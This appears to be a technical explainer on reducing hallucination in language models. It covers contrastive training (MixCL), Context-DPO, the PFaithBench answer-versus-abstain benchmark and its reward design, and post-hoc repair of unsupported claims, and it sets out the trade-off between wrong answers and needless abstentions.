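Maximum likelihood only trains a model to imitate reference responses. *Contrastive learning* also shows it specific errors to avoid. In MixCL, from Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, training has three steps:

1. Find a wrong or irrelevant statement that the model might confuse with the right one, either by searching Wikipedia or by having the model write one.
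2. Swap part of it into the right statement. For example, "Paris" becomes "Montreal, Quebec, Canada" in a sentence about where the footballer Thierry Henry was born.
3. Train the model to make the original words more likely and the swapped words less likely.

The loss for an original word is −log p, as in ordinary training, and for a swapped word it is −log(1 − p). If the model gives the swapped word "Montreal" a probability of 0.4, that word adds 0.51 to the loss. At 0.1, it adds 0.11.

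Three experts checked replies from a model trained with MixCL in Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. They judged 89% factual on familiar topics and 87% on new ones, compared with 76% and 82% for the same kind of model without this training. The MixCL model generates replies from what it learned in training, without a source passage, so these results measure factual accuracy, not faithfulness to a source. Sun and colleagues also report that the model tends to forget knowledge as it trains, which may explain its weaker results on new topics.

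Preference training with DPO applies the same idea to whole responses, one preferred and one rejected. If the *gain* of a response is the change in its log probability since training began, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [gain of the preferred response − gain of the rejected response])

Here σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference affects the loss. Suppose the preferred response is "It was built in 1884" and the rejected one adds "and it is open to visitors". The shared opening words have the same probabilities in both responses, so those probabilities cancel out. Training therefore acts on the model's choice between ending the sentence and adding the remark.

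*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* also tested Context-DPO, a version of this training meant to make models follow their passages. The table shows the share of exact answers on passages with altered facts.

| Model and training | ConFiQA, one altered fact | ConFiQA, several altered facts | *FaithEval* | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 49.0% | 22.5% | 53.1% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Context-DPO | 76.7% | 67.7% | 53.7% | 45.8% |
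| Qwen3-8B, original | 64.2% | 50.2% | 23.8% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, Context-DPO | 63.9% | 50.1% | 24.0% | 44.9% |

Llama improved greatly on ConFiQA but hardly at all on the other two tests. The team that developed Context-DPO also built ConFiQA, so the method may have taught Llama to handle that kind of passage without making it more faithful in general. Qwen barely changed on any test. It can improve, though, since another training method, CANOE, raised its score in the first column to 86.5%.

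These scores don't show whether the model avoids unsupported additions, or whether it recognises that a passage doesn't contain an answer.

### PFaithBench: answering and abstaining on the same question

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether a model changes its behaviour when the evidence disappears. Its test, PFaithBench, contains 3,344 pairs of contexts. Both contexts in a pair go with the same question, but only one is sufficient to answer it. For example, one passage mentions the start of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852", and the other is identical but omits those words. When asked when Massachusetts first required schooling, the model should answer 1852 in the first case and "I don't know" in the second.

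The pairs come from four sources:

- 1,000 questions that need several facts, where the researchers replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one
- 762 questions about a single passage, which a language model edited to remove the answer
- 791 ConFiQA questions with accurate passages, edited in the same way
- the same 791 questions with passages that give a false answer.

Two students checked the edited passages. Every model had instructions to use only the context and to reply "I don't know" if the context was insufficient. A language-model judge then sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The table gives averages across the four sources for some of the models. The last column counts pairs in which the model answered correctly with the sufficient context and abstained with the insufficient one.

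| Model | Answered without enough evidence | Abstained despite enough evidence | Right in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

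Answering without enough evidence was the more common error for 34 of the 39 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Reasoning doubled this error for Qwen3.6-27B but nearly halved it for Qwen3.5-9B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers during training may be one cause.

Some of these errors are open to dispute. One passage gives the singer Camila Cabello's birthplace as Havana but doesn't mention her native language. Llama 3.3 70B inferred that it was Spanish, which counted as an error. The passage doesn't establish this, but many readers would accept the inference, and it is quite different from inventing a date.

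#### The rewards

Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach both behaviours. The model tries several responses to each question and receives these rewards.

| Context | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Unlike a reward for correct answers alone, this one punishes a correct answer from memory when the context doesn't support it. We can work out when it encourages a model to answer. Let s be the probability that the context is sufficient, and c the probability that the model answers correctly if it is. The expected rewards are

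answering: s × c − (1 − s)

abstaining: −s + (1 − s)

Answering is therefore better than abstaining when s is greater than 2 / (3 + c). If c is 0.8, the threshold is about 0.53. A model that couldn't tell sufficient contexts from insufficient ones would then do best to always answer if 75% of its training contexts were sufficient, and to always abstain if 25% were. The mix of training examples should therefore matter most for contexts that are hard for the model to classify.

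#### The effect of the mix

The researchers varied the share of sufficient contexts in training from 0% to 100%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the figure for questions that need several facts, then the figure for questions about a single passage.

| Sufficient contexts in training | Answered without enough evidence | Abstained despite enough evidence | Right in both cases |
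|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.6% / 45.4% | 6.5% / 6.0% | 30.0% / 39.5% |
| 0% | 10.5% / 2.2% | 84.7% / 80.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| 25% | 28.8% / 9.6% | 12.1% / 15.0% | 47.9% / 65.1% |
| 50% | 17.8% / 13.3% | 13.6% / 10.5% | 59.1% / 73.4% |
| 75% | 36.1% / 34.5% | 5.9% / 3.0% | 49.4% / 59.7% |
| 100% | 99.6% / 99.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 0.3% |

With an equal mix of sufficient and insufficient contexts, the share of pairs that the model handled correctly almost doubled, but needless abstentions on questions that need several facts also rose, from 6.5% to 13.6%. With only sufficient contexts, the model answered almost everything, and with only insufficient ones, it abstained most of the time. A developer who measured only one kind of error could mistake either extreme for a success.

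Sufficient and insufficient training contexts also need to come from the same kinds of question. In one experiment, all the sufficient contexts came from questions that need several facts, and all the insufficient ones from questions about a single passage. Llama then answered 63.4% of the multi-fact questions when the context was insufficient, and declined 61.7% of the single-passage questions when it was sufficient. Swapping the sources reversed the errors and made them even more common. The model had apparently learned to recognise the style of each dataset instead of checking whether the passage contained the answer. Training on both kinds of context for every question avoided this.

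After this training, scores for mathematics, knowledge and following instructions mostly stayed close to where they started, although Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one knowledge test fell from 34.9% to 31.0%. Zhang and colleagues trained only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and measured only whether a model answered and whether the answer was correct. A model could therefore do well and still add unsupported remarks to a longer response.

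### When abstention discards good answers

Abstaining prevents a wrong answer only if the model would have given one. Some unsupported answers are correct, and a more cautious model withholds some of those too. The PFaithBench results allow an estimate of this loss. The table compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on insufficient contexts. One was trained only on sufficient contexts, so it nearly always answers, and the other was trained on an equal mix of sufficient and insufficient contexts.

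| Questions | Sufficient contexts in training | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need several facts | 100% | 52.8% | 46.8% | 0.4% |
| Need several facts | 50% | 10.4% | 7.4% | 82.2% |
| About a single passage | 100% | 12.7% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| About a single passage | 50% | 1.4% | 11.8% | 86.7% |

On questions about a single passage, the cautious version gave 75 points fewer wrong answers and only 11 points fewer correct ones. On questions that need several facts, it gave 39 points fewer wrong answers but 42 points fewer correct ones. The remaining passages may have given useful clues to the correct answers that were lost, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

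Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −k. If unsupported answers are correct with probability m, abstaining is better on average when

k > m / (1 − m)

For the questions about a single passage, m is about 0.13, so abstaining is better if k is above 0.15. For the questions that need several facts, m is about 0.53 and the threshold rises to 1.13. A trivia app could reasonably let the model guess on those, but a medical system usually shouldn't, because the harm from a wrong dose can far outweigh the benefit of a right one.

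### Repairing a finished response

Developers can have the model recite its evidence before it answers, but that checks the evidence but not the final wording. They can also let the model write freely and correct the response afterwards. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from August 2026, tests three kinds of repair on responses from *RAGTruth*.

A trained detector first picked out 916 of 2,700 responses as likely to contain an error. A program split these into 7,926 claims, and a language model estimated whether the source supported each one. The system then repaired the 3,014 claims with an estimated probability of support below 0.5:

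- Removal deletes the claim.
- Extraction replaces it with the most similar piece of the source, or deletes it if that piece fails a final check.
- Rewriting has a language model correct the claim. If the new version fails the check, the system tries extraction and then removal.

The final check rejects names, numbers and dates that aren't in the source, and estimates again how well the source supports the text. For example, one response included the claims that a woman was arrested on March 26 and that she could face 15 years in prison. The source supported only the possible prison term. Removal deleted both claims, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

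Three language models judged the responses before and after repair. The last three columns show by how many percentage points each kind of repair reduced the share of responses that a judge labelled unfaithful.

| Repair | Claims kept | Text kept | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 62.0% | 64.3% | 39.19 | 26.09 | 4.26 |
| Extraction | 71.6% | 74.8% | 31.66 | 22.27 | 2.84 |
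| Rewriting | 79.3% | 80.1% | 28.38 | 20.85 | 1.53 |

The evidence that repair helps is much stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but the measured gain from rewriting was 28.38 points with Qwen as the judge and 1.53 with Gemma. Gemma labelled nearly every response unfaithful, including 97.7% of those that human annotators had marked as clean, so it could hardly detect an improvement. Qwen and Llama were also far too strict, and Qwen belongs to the same model family as the system that chose which claims to repair.

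Repair also changed claims that were probably fine. Of the flagged claims the researchers could match to the human annotations, only 40% overlapped with a marked error. The detector wrongly picked out 176 clean responses, and the system edited 147 of them (83.5%). Removal left 74.6% of the text in the clean responses, and rewriting left 90.0%. Another 1,581 clean responses passed the detector and stayed unchanged, but so did 203 responses with marked errors.

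The amount of text kept doesn't show how useful the result is. In one case, extraction replaced a claim about a restaurant's classy atmosphere with a complaint that its menu was overwhelming. The new sentence came from the source but didn't serve the same purpose. The rewriting version deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims instead of rewriting them. Nobody asked human readers which version they preferred, so the study can't establish whether the extra faithfulness from removal is worth the lost content.

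### Weighing the costs

A copied sentence, a refusal and a response with half its claims deleted can all get perfect scores for faithfulness. Developers therefore also need to measure helpfulness, both on questions the passages answer and on questions they don't. The right balance depends on the use. Copied sentences are a serious fault in a chatbot but may be acceptable in a tool that looks up regulations. Deleting a doubtful claim may improve a restaurant description, but deleting a true warning from medical advice could be dangerous.

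CAD can make a good answer worse without any visible sign, whereas when a model abstains, the user can at least see that something is missing. If developers can train the model, training on paired contexts has the best evidence, because PFaithBench measured wrong answers and needless refusals together. Repair suits systems whose generator the developer can't change, but its results are limited by how well the detector identifies what to repair.

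None of these methods checks whether the passage is true. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* warned that a faithful model could spread errors from unreliable sources. Training on paired contexts made Llama 3.1 8B follow 47.0% of false ConFiQA passages, up from 29.6%, even though the training data contained no deliberately false passages. One false ConFiQA passage gives Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan. Llama 3.3 70B wrote in its reasoning that this didn't fit with her birth in Havana, then answered "Catalan" as instructed.

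The more faithful a generator is, the more the quality of its answers depends on the selector. Suppose that, on questions where the passage and the model's memory disagree, memory is right 10% of the time and a better selector raises the share of right passages from 70% to 90%. If the generator follows the passage half the time, accuracy rises from 40% to 50%. If it always follows the passage, accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, which is twice the gain.
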